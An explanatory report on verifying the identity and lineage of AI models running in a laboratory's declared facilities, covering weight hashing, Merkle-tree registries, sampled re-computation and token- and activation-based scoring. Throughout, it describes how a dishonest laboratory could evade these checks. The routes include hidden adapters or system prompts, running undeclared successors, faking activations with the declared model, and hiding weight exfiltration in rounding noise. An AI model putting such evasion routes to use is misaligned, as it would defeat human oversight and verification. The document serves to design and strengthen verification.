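# Verifying the identity and lineage of AI models running in declared facilities

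## What must a verifier establish about a laboratory's internal models?

AI laboratories train models that they never release, or release only months later. Meanwhile, the company uses some of these models internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. An agreement that limits automated AI research, whether between rival states or between a government and its own companies, would need a way for an outsider to find out which models are running in a laboratory's data centres and how the laboratory made them. In the literature on this problem, which borrows its terms from computer security, the "prover" runs the facility and makes declarations about its models, and the "verifier" checks those declarations. The verifier could be a national inspectorate, an international body or the rival state itself.

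### What a model consists of

A language model is mostly its weights, a set of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions or more. The architecture specifies how a computer multiplies and adds those numbers to turn an input into an output. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, called tokens, that the model can process. The numerical format sets how many bits the computer uses for each weight, commonly 16 or 8. A scaffold of standing instructions, tools and ordinary program code surrounds the model and lets it search files, run programs or hand parts of a task to copies of itself.

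A change to any of these parts can change what the system does. The same weights give slightly different answers in a coarser numerical format, and with better tools they can complete tasks that the model alone cannot. A declaration that covers only the weights therefore leaves part of the system undeclared.

Training produces the weights in a long series of small corrections. At each step the computer runs the model on a batch of data, calculates a "loss" that measures how bad the outputs were, and moves every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered it. In its simplest form the rule is

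θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight and η for the size of the step. Every so often the laboratory saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints one step apart are different files that behave almost identically, and two checkpoints a month apart may differ a great deal in ability. Nothing in the mathematics marks the point where one model ends and its successor begins, so an agreement has to draw that line itself.

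### Why internal use matters

A verifier may need to examine a laboratory's models before they reach the public, because AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had worked less time than the humans. People still set the priorities there, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

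Early access to a better model seems to be worth something, though the evidence is weaker. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's Codex product, who wrote that having the Astra model before general release had let the company move some plans forward by six months. That is one manager's impression, and it concerns product plans more than research. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and reported a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) predicts that incentives will widen the gap, because public release takes safeguards, interfaces and legal work, which slow down a laboratory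 that is racing to improve its own research tools.

Proposed rules have begun to address internal use. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation to include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei's company, Anthropic, will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Patel would add a rule that no model may build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. All of these rules bar a particular model from a particular kind of work until a particular date, so an inspector can apply them only by identifying which model is doing the work.

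An episode at OpenAI shows why a verifier needs to check how a laboratory labels its models. On 7 August 2026 the company placed extra security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, OpenAI reports, the computing power it allotted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the share going to other model classes, which the restrictions did not cover, rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI could see this shift in its own records, but an outsider would have had to take the company's word for which jobs were Astra.

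Testing the products a laboratory sells would not tell a verifier enough about its internal models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that such tests miss "unsafe R&D uses" and other non-public deployments. They add that a dishonest company might recognise the tester and serve a different model, and that behaviour alone may not reveal a model's training history.

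### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a laboratory declares a single model, A, and registers its weights with the verifier. The statement "the laboratory is running the model it declared" then combines four claims, any of which can be true while another is false.

- This file is the declared model (the file claim). The weights on the disk match the registered weights bit for bit. The laboratory may still have lied about how it made them: it registered A as the product of licensed books and code, when in fact it trained A on the answers of a stronger model that it never mentioned.

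- This output came from that file (the output claim). The verifier runs the file on the same prompt and gets the same answer. But the file could be a later checkpoint of A that the laboratory never registered, in which case the file claim is false.

- That file came from the declared training (the training claim). The laboratory's account of how it trained A is true down to the last batch of data. Meanwhile a tenth of its chips are running something else.

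- Nothing else is running (the completeness claim). A really is the only model in the building. The laboratory then hands over a log of A's answers in which an employee has rewritten the awkward ones, so the output claim fails.

Technical work on verification usually addresses one or two of these and assumes the rest. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether a power meter can put a ceiling on undeclared computation. It has to assume that the declared computation really ran, because a meter reading cannot confirm that, and it leaves the confirmation to other methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) seek assurance that the code and weights under evaluation are the same ones that the developer deploys or trains. This would show that the inspectors had tested the right model, but not whether a second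 model was running elsewhere in the facility.

The completeness claim, that nothing else is running, should apply only to the declared facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets a similar limit. It proposes that a verifier record hashes of all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the prover must later account for that traffic with its declared jobs. The proposal covers only known clusters and does not address the search for secret ones.

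### One declared model and three possible secrets

The laboratory that declared A might secretly be running any of the following.

1. A descendant of A. The laboratory took A's weights and trained them further, merged them with another model's or compressed them. Most of what A learned carries over, and the new weights may lie numerically close to the old ones.

2. A distilled successor of A. The laboratory started from fresh weights and trained them on A's outputs. The new model may share A's knowledge and habits of phrasing, but it contains none of A's numbers and may have a different architecture.

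3. An unrelated new model. It has its own weights and its own data, and owes nothing to A's weights or outputs. A may still have helped to write the training code.

The descendant, the distilled successor and the unrelated model all count as undeclared successors, and a waiting period would presumably apply to each, but they leave very different traces. Comparing weights might expose the descendant but would not expose the distilled successor. Comparing answers might link the distilled successor to A, though it should not link the unrelated model to anything.

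How the laboratory uses the secret model matters as much as where it came from. If the laboratory substitutes this successor for A and uses it to answer requests addressed to A, the output claim is false, and a check on A's supposed answers might expose the substitution. If it runs the successor alongside A, everything it says about A may be true, including its claims about A's weights, outputs and training, and only the completeness claim is false. A verifier who has examined only A has no evidence about whether the completeness claim is true.

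### A prover who does not want to be caught

How strong the checks must be depends on what kind of adversary the verifier expects. Cryptographers long worked with two types: a semi-honest party, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, and a malicious party, who may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) judged the semi-honest model too weak for many real settings, and protection against malicious parties excessive and computationally demanding. They defined a third type, the covert adversary, who will break the rules in any way available but does not want to be caught.

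They had in mind parties who jointly compute something from private data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, carries the idea over to AI agreements. A state that openly abandons an agreement needs no detecting, so the verifier can concentrate on states that want to cheat and keep the benefits of membership. Cheating does not pay for them if

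p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost to the cheat when detection comes, and G the expected gain.

Random sampling can make p large with relatively few checks. If 1% of the entries in a prover's job records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if only one entry in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need roughly 30,000 checks to get back to 95%. Sampling also cannot catch a job that the prover never recorded, so the completeness claim needs a different kind of evidence.

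The other two terms are less reassuring. G could be very large if an undeclared successor promised a lasting lead over a rival, and then even a high chance of detection might not deter cheating. C depends on whether an alarm leads to blame. Cankaya notes that a failed check looks the same whether the cause was cheating, a bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. A prover who can plead malfunction therefore risks less, but if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system beforehand to learn its usual faults, and agree on steps of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice.

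Verification also puts the prover at risk. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the verifier is a hostile government that wants to steal the weights, code and data it inspects.

### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and zero-knowledge proofs

Four tools from cryptography let a prover bind itself to facts about its models without handing the models over.

A hash is a short digest of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half of those 256 unpredictably. Two parties can therefore compare enormous files by comparing their hashes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that uses hashes this way. An engineer submits a training job and gets back the trained model with a signed record. A verifier can later upload the model or dataset file to check whether its hash matches the one in the record.

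A commitment is a value, usually a hash, that the prover publishes now so that others can check the underlying data later. If the laboratory sends the verifier the hash of A's weights in March, it cannot produce a different file in June and pass it off as the March version. (For data that someone could guess, such as a yes or a no, the prover adds a long random string before hashing, or the verifier could simply try every possibility.)

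A Merkle tree commits to many items at once. Take four checkpoints, W₁ to W₄, write H for the hash function and a vertical bar for joining two strings end to end. The prover calculates

- a hash of each checkpoint: h₁ = H(W₁), h₂ = H(W₂), h₃ = H(W₃), h₄ = H(W₄)
- a hash of each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁ | h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ | h₄)
- the root: R = H(h₁₂ | h₃₄)

and publishes only R. Later the verifier asks to check W₃. The prover supplies W₃ along with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes W₃ to get h₃, joins it to h₄ and hashes again to get h₃₄, joins h₁₂ to that, hashes once more and compares the result with R. If they match, W₃ was among the four, and the verifier has learned nothing of the other checkpoints except two digests. For a million checkpoints the prover would need to supply only 20 digests. But the root covers only what the prover put into the tree. A fifth checkpoint that the laboratory left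 out leaves no gap for anyone to notice.

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the private data behind it. For model A, the laboratory could prove that it holds weights whose hash matches the registered one, and that those weights give a particular answer to a particular prompt. A valid proof would establish both claims without revealing the weights, but it would not show that the laboratory's other chips were idle. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a fallback for when they mature, and for now prefers to repeat sampled computations in an isolated room at the prover's facility.

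### What two frameworks ask for

Baker and colleagues base their framework on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Companies would confidentially declare their large computing clusters and how they use them. These declarations would include model weights, training and usage data, and training code. The verifier would then check that the declarations are "correct and complete", a goal the framework splits into four subgoals.

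| Subgoal | What the verifier confirms | Bearing on model A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The prover did the training and produced the outputs as declared | File, output and training claims |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code obey the rules | Whether A, once identified, is permitted |
| 2.A | Known clusters do no large undeclared work | Completeness claim |
| 2.B | No large hidden clusters exist | Outside the declared facility |

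The split matters because a prover needs to defeat only one subgoal. A rational cheat will pick the one where detection is least likely, so, as a rule of thumb, the whole regime is only as strong as the chance of detection there. Excellent checks on subgoal A add little if nobody can tell what the remaining chips are doing.

Cankaya starts from sample rules that rival governments might adopt. Developers would report AI systems during and after training, and would commit every checkpoint, with its intermediate training data, to at least one independent body. The same rules would apply to scaffolds. No system could go into use, "including internal-only deployment", until it was on an approved list. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the computation used in training, reveal too little to enforce rules like these, and wants evidence that can single out every individual run of a model. The paper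 is an open draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes.

The two proposals differ most on small amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Training a frontier model would easily exceed that threshold, but running one for a few dozen researchers might not, and they concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous. They think only two of their six verification layers, security features inside the chips and taps on the network between them, might detect such use. Both still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state's efforts to evade them.

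## What does a hash of the weights prove?

A hash can settle the file claim, that the weights on a laboratory's disk are the ones it registered, with little computation and near certainty, as long as both sides agreed beforehand on exactly what to hash. Suppose model A has 405 billion parameters, like the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and the laboratory stores each one in two bytes. The weights then take up 405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes, or 810 GB.

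### From a folder of files to one number

A large generative model usually comes as many files, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that handles this with a manifest, which lists every file in the bundle with its hash. The manifest can cover the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so a swapped tokenizer can be detected even if the weights are unchanged.

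A registry that hashes whole files will get different hashes if an engineer saves the same weights again as 200 files instead of 100. Hashing each tensor (one block of weights, such as a single matrix in a single layer) would avoid this. The design of Sigstore's *model_signing* software library allows for tensors, but the library so far supports only files and pieces of files, known as shards.

A registry based on tensors could work like this:

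1. The prover and verifier fix a layout: the order of the tensors, the numerical format, the order of bytes within each number and the size of the blocks.
2. A computer cuts each tensor into blocks and hashes every block.
3. It combines the block hashes in pairs, as in any Merkle tree, until each tensor has one digest.
4. It combines the tensor digests into a single root for the model.
5. The verifier enters the root in the registry, along with the layout version and the hashes of the configuration and tokenizer.

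The root hash depends on how the weights are arranged for hashing, as well as on their values. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that hashes models on the graphics chips that run them. The system can join all the layers end to end before cutting them up, or build a separate tree for each layer, and the two methods give different roots for identical weights.

Larger blocks take fewer digests to open, but each one exposes more of the laboratory's secret weights. *Sentry* uses blocks of 8,192 bytes by default, while *PoGO* (2025), a scheme for rewarding model training on a blockchain, suggests pieces of about 10 MB. With 10 MB pieces, A has 81,000 of them, and the prover can open any one by supplying 17 digests, or 544 bytes, which exposes five million weights. With 8,192-byte blocks, A has about 99 million, and opening one takes 27 digests and exposes 4,096 weights.

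### What hashing costs

The time needed to hash a model is its size divided by the speed of the slower step, reading or hashing. If storage delivers 5 GB a second and hashing is at least as fast, A takes 162 seconds.

Hashing may not keep up on an ordinary processor. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the algorithm. At that rate, A would take about 41 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives similar figures for SHA-256, with several minutes for 100 GB and tens of minutes for sizes near a terabyte.

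Ordinary SHA-256 is slow on big files because each step must wait for the previous one. A Merkle tree removes most of this waiting by letting many processors hash blocks at once, which is why the hash function BLAKE3 uses one. On an A100 GPU, *Sentry* hashed GPT2-XL about 52 times faster than the CPU did, using SHA-256 for both. *Sentry* also produced identical digests on four types of Nvidia GPU, which matters to a verifier who wants to repeat the check on different hardware.

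Cankaya's sample rules would require developers to commit a hash of every checkpoint, and even that seems feasible. A thousand checkpoints of A total 810 TB and would take 45 hours to hash at 5 GB a second, which is little work compared with a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Storage is probably the heavier burden, because the laboratory must keep each checkpoint file for its hash to remain useful to the verifier.

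### Who does the hashing

Most of these tools come from supply-chain security, where a customer downloads a model and wants to know that nobody tampered with it on the way. Gan and Ghodsi therefore assume that the people who sign and check the model are honest. In an inspection, the laboratory under suspicion holds the file. If it does the hashing alone and sends the verifier the result, the verifier has a commitment to some file, but that file could be an older model or random bytes instead of A.

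Baker and colleagues treat identifying a model as a step towards running tests on it, which suggests a remedy. At registration, equipment that the verifier trusts would read the file once, hash it and run the tests on that same copy. The test results would then be tied to that hash, which is all that later checks would need.

### Small changes, new hashes

One more training step slightly changes many of A's weights and produces a new root, which resembles the old one no more than an unrelated model's would. Digests for each layer help a little, because if the laboratory froze most layers and retrained the rest, the digests of the frozen layers still match. Gan and Ghodsi offer layer digests partly for auditing this kind of fine-tuning. No layer digests match if the training changed every layer.

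*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a geometric sketch that could in principle link nearby checkpoints. The sketch multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors, which gives a smaller table of numbers that changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. But the paper's protocol for checking training histories then hashes the table down to one digest, so comparing published digests shows only whether the tables are identical. To measure how close two checkpoints are, a verifier would need the tables themselves.

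Changing the numerical precision of the weights, known as quantisation, also changes the hash. Laboratories have good reasons to do this, such as fitting a model on a single server. A server with eight 80 GB H100 chips has 640 GB of chip memory. A model with 405 billion weights needs 810 GB at two bytes per weight, but only 405 GB at one byte. Meta's announcement of its model of this size, quoted by the blogger Willison, mentions that quantisation lets it run on a single server.

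The change in behaviour seems small. The model card for *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* reports that the 8-bit version of a smaller Llama ran 1.5 times as fast as the original, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 83.3 to 83.2 and its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, fell from 95.3 to 94.3. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Neural Magic (2024) found that an 8-bit version kept 98.7% of the original's average benchmark score. Tests of the 16-bit file therefore reveal a good deal about the 8-bit one, but the hashes do not show that the two files are related.

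Reordering neurons is the oddest case, because the new file computes the same function. Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, 5x), and output y = 3h₁ + 4h₂. The file stores the incoming weights (2, 5) and the outgoing weights (3, 4). After swapping the neurons it stores (5, 2) and (4, 3). Both versions turn x = 1 into 26 and agree on every other input, yet their hashes differ completely. More generally, take a layer that computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ acts on each neuron separately. For any reordering P,

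(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

A layer with 1,000 hidden neurons has 1,000! equivalent orderings, a number 2,568 digits long. On real chips, reordering the neurons may change the last digits of the outputs, because the chip adds the terms in a different order. The agreed layout could specify a standard order, but the weights could still be changed in other ways without changing the function. In the tiny network, for example, one could double a neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight.

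Because of this brittleness, exact hashes suit a registry of approved weights but are nearly useless for recognising banned ones. If the verifier keeps a list of approved models, any unknown hash counts as unapproved, so a laboratory gains nothing by disguising a copy of an approved model. The brittleness does cause problems for honest operators whose software rearranges weights for speed, because their hashes no longer match the list. If the verifier keeps a list of banned models instead, a trivial change to a banned file gives it a hash that isn't on the list.

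### New behaviour, same hash

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model. In the common type, called LoRA, the laboratory leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, U and V, so that the model behaves as if its weights were

W′ = W + UV

If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it holds about 268 million numbers. An adapter with 16 columns in U and 16 rows in V adds 524,288 numbers, or 0.2% as many. The laboratory can merge the adapter by storing W′ in place of W, which changes the hash. Or it can keep U and V in a separate file and add their effect as the model runs. The system behaves the same either way, apart from rounding, but if the adapter is kept separate, the hash of the base file still matches the registry.

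Making an adapter takes little hardware by a laboratory's standards. Engineers at the data company Snowflake describe fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on one server with eight H100s, using LoRA and several memory-saving methods.

Adding a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request, requires no training. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a check on companies that run open models for customers, gives three examples of what such a company might do in secret: lower the numerical precision, fine-tune the model, or add a system prompt. A hash of the weights would reveal the lower precision, and the fine-tuning if it altered the file, but not the prompt. It also would not reveal that the laboratory had given the model new tools.

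### Designing the registry

An agreement therefore has to define what counts as a registered system. The easiest option is to register every numerical format that the laboratory deploys. Cankaya lists the exact weights "in the deployed quantization format" among what an inspector needs to repeat a computation precisely. A registry with only A's 16-bit master copy would not help if the servers ran the 8-bit version.

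The verifier also needs to know that the 8-bit file came from the approved master. Trusted equipment can repeat the conversion and compare roots if the conversion software is deterministic and the laboratory declares the software version, the settings and any data it used to choose the rounding. *PoGO* proposes a check that takes less computation, in which the prover reveals a randomly chosen piece of the full-precision weights and checkers compare it with the matching region of the 4-bit version, allowing for rounding. According to the paper, checking one piece is unlikely to catch a sophisticated forgery, and the allowance for rounding could also let small alterations pass. For an important model, repeating the whole conversion seems worth the effort.

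Adapters should have entries of their own, tied to the base model they modify, because the tests apply to the pair. Spoczynski and Melara call for checks that cover both parts and preserve the link between them, and they argue that current systems cannot yet vouch for a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while checking each part efficiently. The hashing itself is simple. A registry could identify a complete system by

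S = H(R_base | R_adapter | H(configuration) | H(scaffold))

where R_base and R_adapter are the Merkle roots of the two sets of weights. Changing any part changes S, and the verifier can still check each part separately. The trouble is the number of combinations. Three formats, 20 adapters and 50 scaffolds make 3,000 systems, and nobody will test them all.

Prompts and tools are the hardest to decide. An agreement about automated research cares a great deal about the set-up that turns a model into a researcher, so leaving scaffolds out would be a serious gap. But engineers may edit prompts many times a day, and AI agents write prompts for one another. A looser version of Cankaya's sample rules could reserve prior approval for weights, adapters and new permissions, and only record everyday edits:

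| Item | What the laboratory files | What must happen before use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in each deployed format | Merkle root, layout version, format | Approval |
| Adapter | Its own root and the root of its base model | Approval together with the base |
| Configuration and tokenizer | Hashes | Approval together with the weights |
| Standing prompts and tool lists | Hashes, each with a random string added | Commitment, with approval for new permissions |
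| Checkpoints not in use | Merkle root | Commitment only |

The laboratory would keep the digests of individual tensors private until challenged, because a rival could use them to learn how many tensors the model has and which ones changed between versions.

Deciding what belongs on the list takes judgement, but once the list exists, checking a system against it is, in Cankaya's words, "an unambiguous and deterministic task".

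### What a match leaves open

A matching hash shows that a copy of A was on the disk when somebody hashed it, but the chips may be running something else. Spoczynski and Melara describe how someone with access to the graphics chip's memory can alter the weights after an ordinary processor has hashed the file and before the model runs. They propose hashing the weights on the graphics chip, inside a hardware-protected area. Their 2025 design relied on future Intel features to prevent tampering, and even with those features, rival states may not trust an American company's chips for verifying the agreement.

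The hash also does not show how or when the laboratory trained the weights. A root registered in March proves that the weights existed by March, but the laboratory might have finished them a year earlier and used them ever since. If a waiting period starts at registration, that undisclosed year at least does not count toward it.

The registry also cannot reveal what the laboratory left out of it. An inspector who hashed every file in the building would find many that matched no entry. Most would be logs, datasets and ordinary software, and the inspector could not tell from the hashes which were models.

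## How can a verifier tell which weights produced an output?

Hashing a file cannot test the output claim that a particular answer came from A's registered weights, but a verifier can test it by giving A the same input again and checking whether it produces the same answer. Repeating every answer would use a large share of the laboratory's computing power, so the proposals rely on random samples.

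### Commit, sample, re-compute

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a check for a company that fears intruders have taken over its servers and are smuggling out the weights inside ordinary answers. Cankaya's system overview applies the same idea to rival states. Taken together, the two designs suggest the following procedure for A:

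1. As A runs, the facility logs each input and output, along with the model version, the software version and the seed (the number that fixes A's random choices).
2. The verifier receives a hash of each record straight away. The prover keeps the record itself, which may contain business secrets or customers' data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and the prover produces the matching records.
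4. A computer in an isolated room at the prover's facility loads the weights, checks them against the registry and runs the logged input again.
5. The verifier learns whether the results agree and little else.

The prover must commit to the records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody outside the verification team can predict or influence the selection, since an adversary who could do so would only need to behave well on the records due for checking. The re-run needs A's actual weights, so it takes place on the prover's premises unless a zero-knowledge proof can replace it.

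The computer feeds A the prompt and the logged answer together. In one pass, A computes its prediction for every position, each based on the logged text up to that point. If A wrote the answer afresh instead, a single early difference would change the rest of the text, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. The single pass is also faster, with a throughput that Rinberg and colleagues put at typically 3 to 10 times that of writing token by token.

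Re-computation can also expose a separate adapter or a secret system prompt, which a hash of the weights misses. Either one changes the model's output, so the logged answer does not match the recomputed predictions.

### Why honest re-runs can differ

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

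- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token, and the rounding errors carry forward. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, these errors can change which one the model outputs.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the same weights can produce visibly different answers to the same prompt. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

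Thinking Machines found that a model's output can vary between identical requests mainly because of batch size, the number of requests a server handles at once. The server's software splits up the sums differently depending on this number, which changes with traffic that the user can't see. Thinking Machines also found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common explanation, plays no part when a language model runs normally. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the result was identical to the bit each time.

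A model's internal values also depend on the chip and software used to run it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared these values across seven Nvidia products. They matched to the last bit across different versions of the A100, and between the H100 and H200, but differed between the A100 and H100. Upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the values by 1 to 5%, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 did not change them.

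One remedy is to make the chips add in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers came out identical, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. The slowdown may be shrinking, since Cankaya cites a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that its V4 models do the same with minimal overhead. But fixing the order across batch sizes doesn't make different types of chip produce identical results, so a verifier must either decide how much difference to accept or record enough about the original run to reproduce its rounding.

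### Scoring the disagreement

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes the statistical approach. Its method for tokens relies on the way many systems pick tokens at random. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The software then adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the same noise, so the choice is almost fixed for them even though it looks random to the user.

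For each position the verifier calculates

score = (ℓ_v + T g_v) − (ℓ_c + T g_c)

where ℓ is a token's logit, g its noise, T the temperature (a setting for how adventurous the choices are), v the token the verifier's run would pick and c the token in the log. Say that T is 1 and the totals come to 6.3 for "Queens", 6.2 for "New" and 2.3 for "Boston". The verifier's run picks "Queens". If the log also has "Queens", the score is 0. If it has "New", the score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. "Boston" would score 4.0, which is much harder to explain away. The method caps very large scores, so that a few freak tokens don't dominate, and averages over many tokens.

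Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts. They varied the type and number of chips to measure how much honest runs differ, then introduced one fault at a time: weights compressed to 4 bits, a coarser 8-bit format for the model's cache of earlier text, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the wrong seed.

They report results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, and uses a stricter version of AUC that counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

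| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline result is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. With false alarms held to 1%, as an inspectorate would surely want, the AUC is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1 at about 1,000. This score does not detect the temperature change at all, but the method does detect it within a few thousand tokens if the verifier uses the same chips and software as the prover.

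The method needs so many tokens because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, so most positions don't help distinguish the two. On Llama 3.1 8B, the logged token matched the verifier's pick about 99% of the time in honest runs and 92% with 4-bit weights.

Comparing the model's internal values, or activations, gives evidence at every position, even where the tokens agree. A layer may have 4,096 or more activations per token, so Karvonen and colleagues reduce storage by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. The prover saves the resulting short list of numbers, and the verifier later computes its own list and measures the distance between the two. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with false alarms again held to 1%, this method reached an AUC of 0.985 for 4-bit weights with two tokens and 1.000 with four. For the 8-bit cache, it needed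 16 tokens to reach 0.998. Storage came to under half a byte per token when the prover and verifier used the same chips, and up to 30 bytes when they used different chips, for the highest accuracy tested.

Activations have a serious weakness for identifying a model, though, because they show that A would have these internal values when reading the text, not that A wrote it. A prover could let an undeclared successor write the answer, run A over it and save A's activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a company would save no money by swapping in a cheaper model this way, because it would still have to run the expensive one. But a laboratory hiding a better model would probably accept the extra expense. Checking the tokens would reveal the substitution, because A with the logged seed would have chosen different words, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where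 the stakes are high. The seed has to be fixed before the answer is generated, or the prover could search for one that fits the text.

Someone also has to decide which software counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different software library, the scores shifted about as much as they did with the 8-bit cache, and the team left those runs out of its main baseline. Including such software in the baseline would let real changes go undetected, but excluding it would penalise a laboratory for its choice of library. An agreement could avoid this problem by naming the permitted software in advance.

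An inspector can't tell from a high score alone what caused it, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. One scored close to the 16-bit original, and another, which advertised an 8-bit version, scored close to an 8-bit version. The other three scored higher, but two of them were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the gap. An inspector who treated those two scores as proof of different weights could have wrongly accused the companies.

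### How much freedom the noise leaves

If honest runs differ, a prover can blame rounding for some mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of tokens in their experiments. They call these "branching points" and model each as a choice between two tokens. A 500-token answer would then contain about 10 such choices, enough to hide about 10 bits of information.

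A more cautious bound counts every token the detector would accept at each position. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this bound put the information an intruder could hide at less than 0.5%, with false alarms below 1%. Smuggling out a terabyte of weights this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The same limit applies to a successor that writes answers under A's name. To pass a strict check on every token, it would have to reproduce A's answer, with a choice between two tokens at about one position in fifty, so its answers could hardly be more useful than A's. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the 2% figure comes from ordinary prompts and that an adversary might find prompts with many more such positions. They leave open how many.

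*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* bases a verification scheme on this limit. The better a permitted computation predicts the data leaving the facility, the less capacity remains for sending out the results of undeclared work.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya relies on exact matching and argues that most of the apparent noise isn't random. In tests on Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models with ordinary software, repeated runs matched to the last bit whenever the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software lets many processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Switching to a different routine removed the problem for one Qwen model, so an agreement could exclude the order-dependent ones.

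To reproduce a run, according to Cankaya, the verifier needs a record of five things:

- the exact chip model
- the exact weights, in the numerical format actually in use
- how the laboratory divides the model among chips, both when it reads a prompt and when it writes an answer
- the versions of all the software, and any custom routines
- the batch size at each pass through the model

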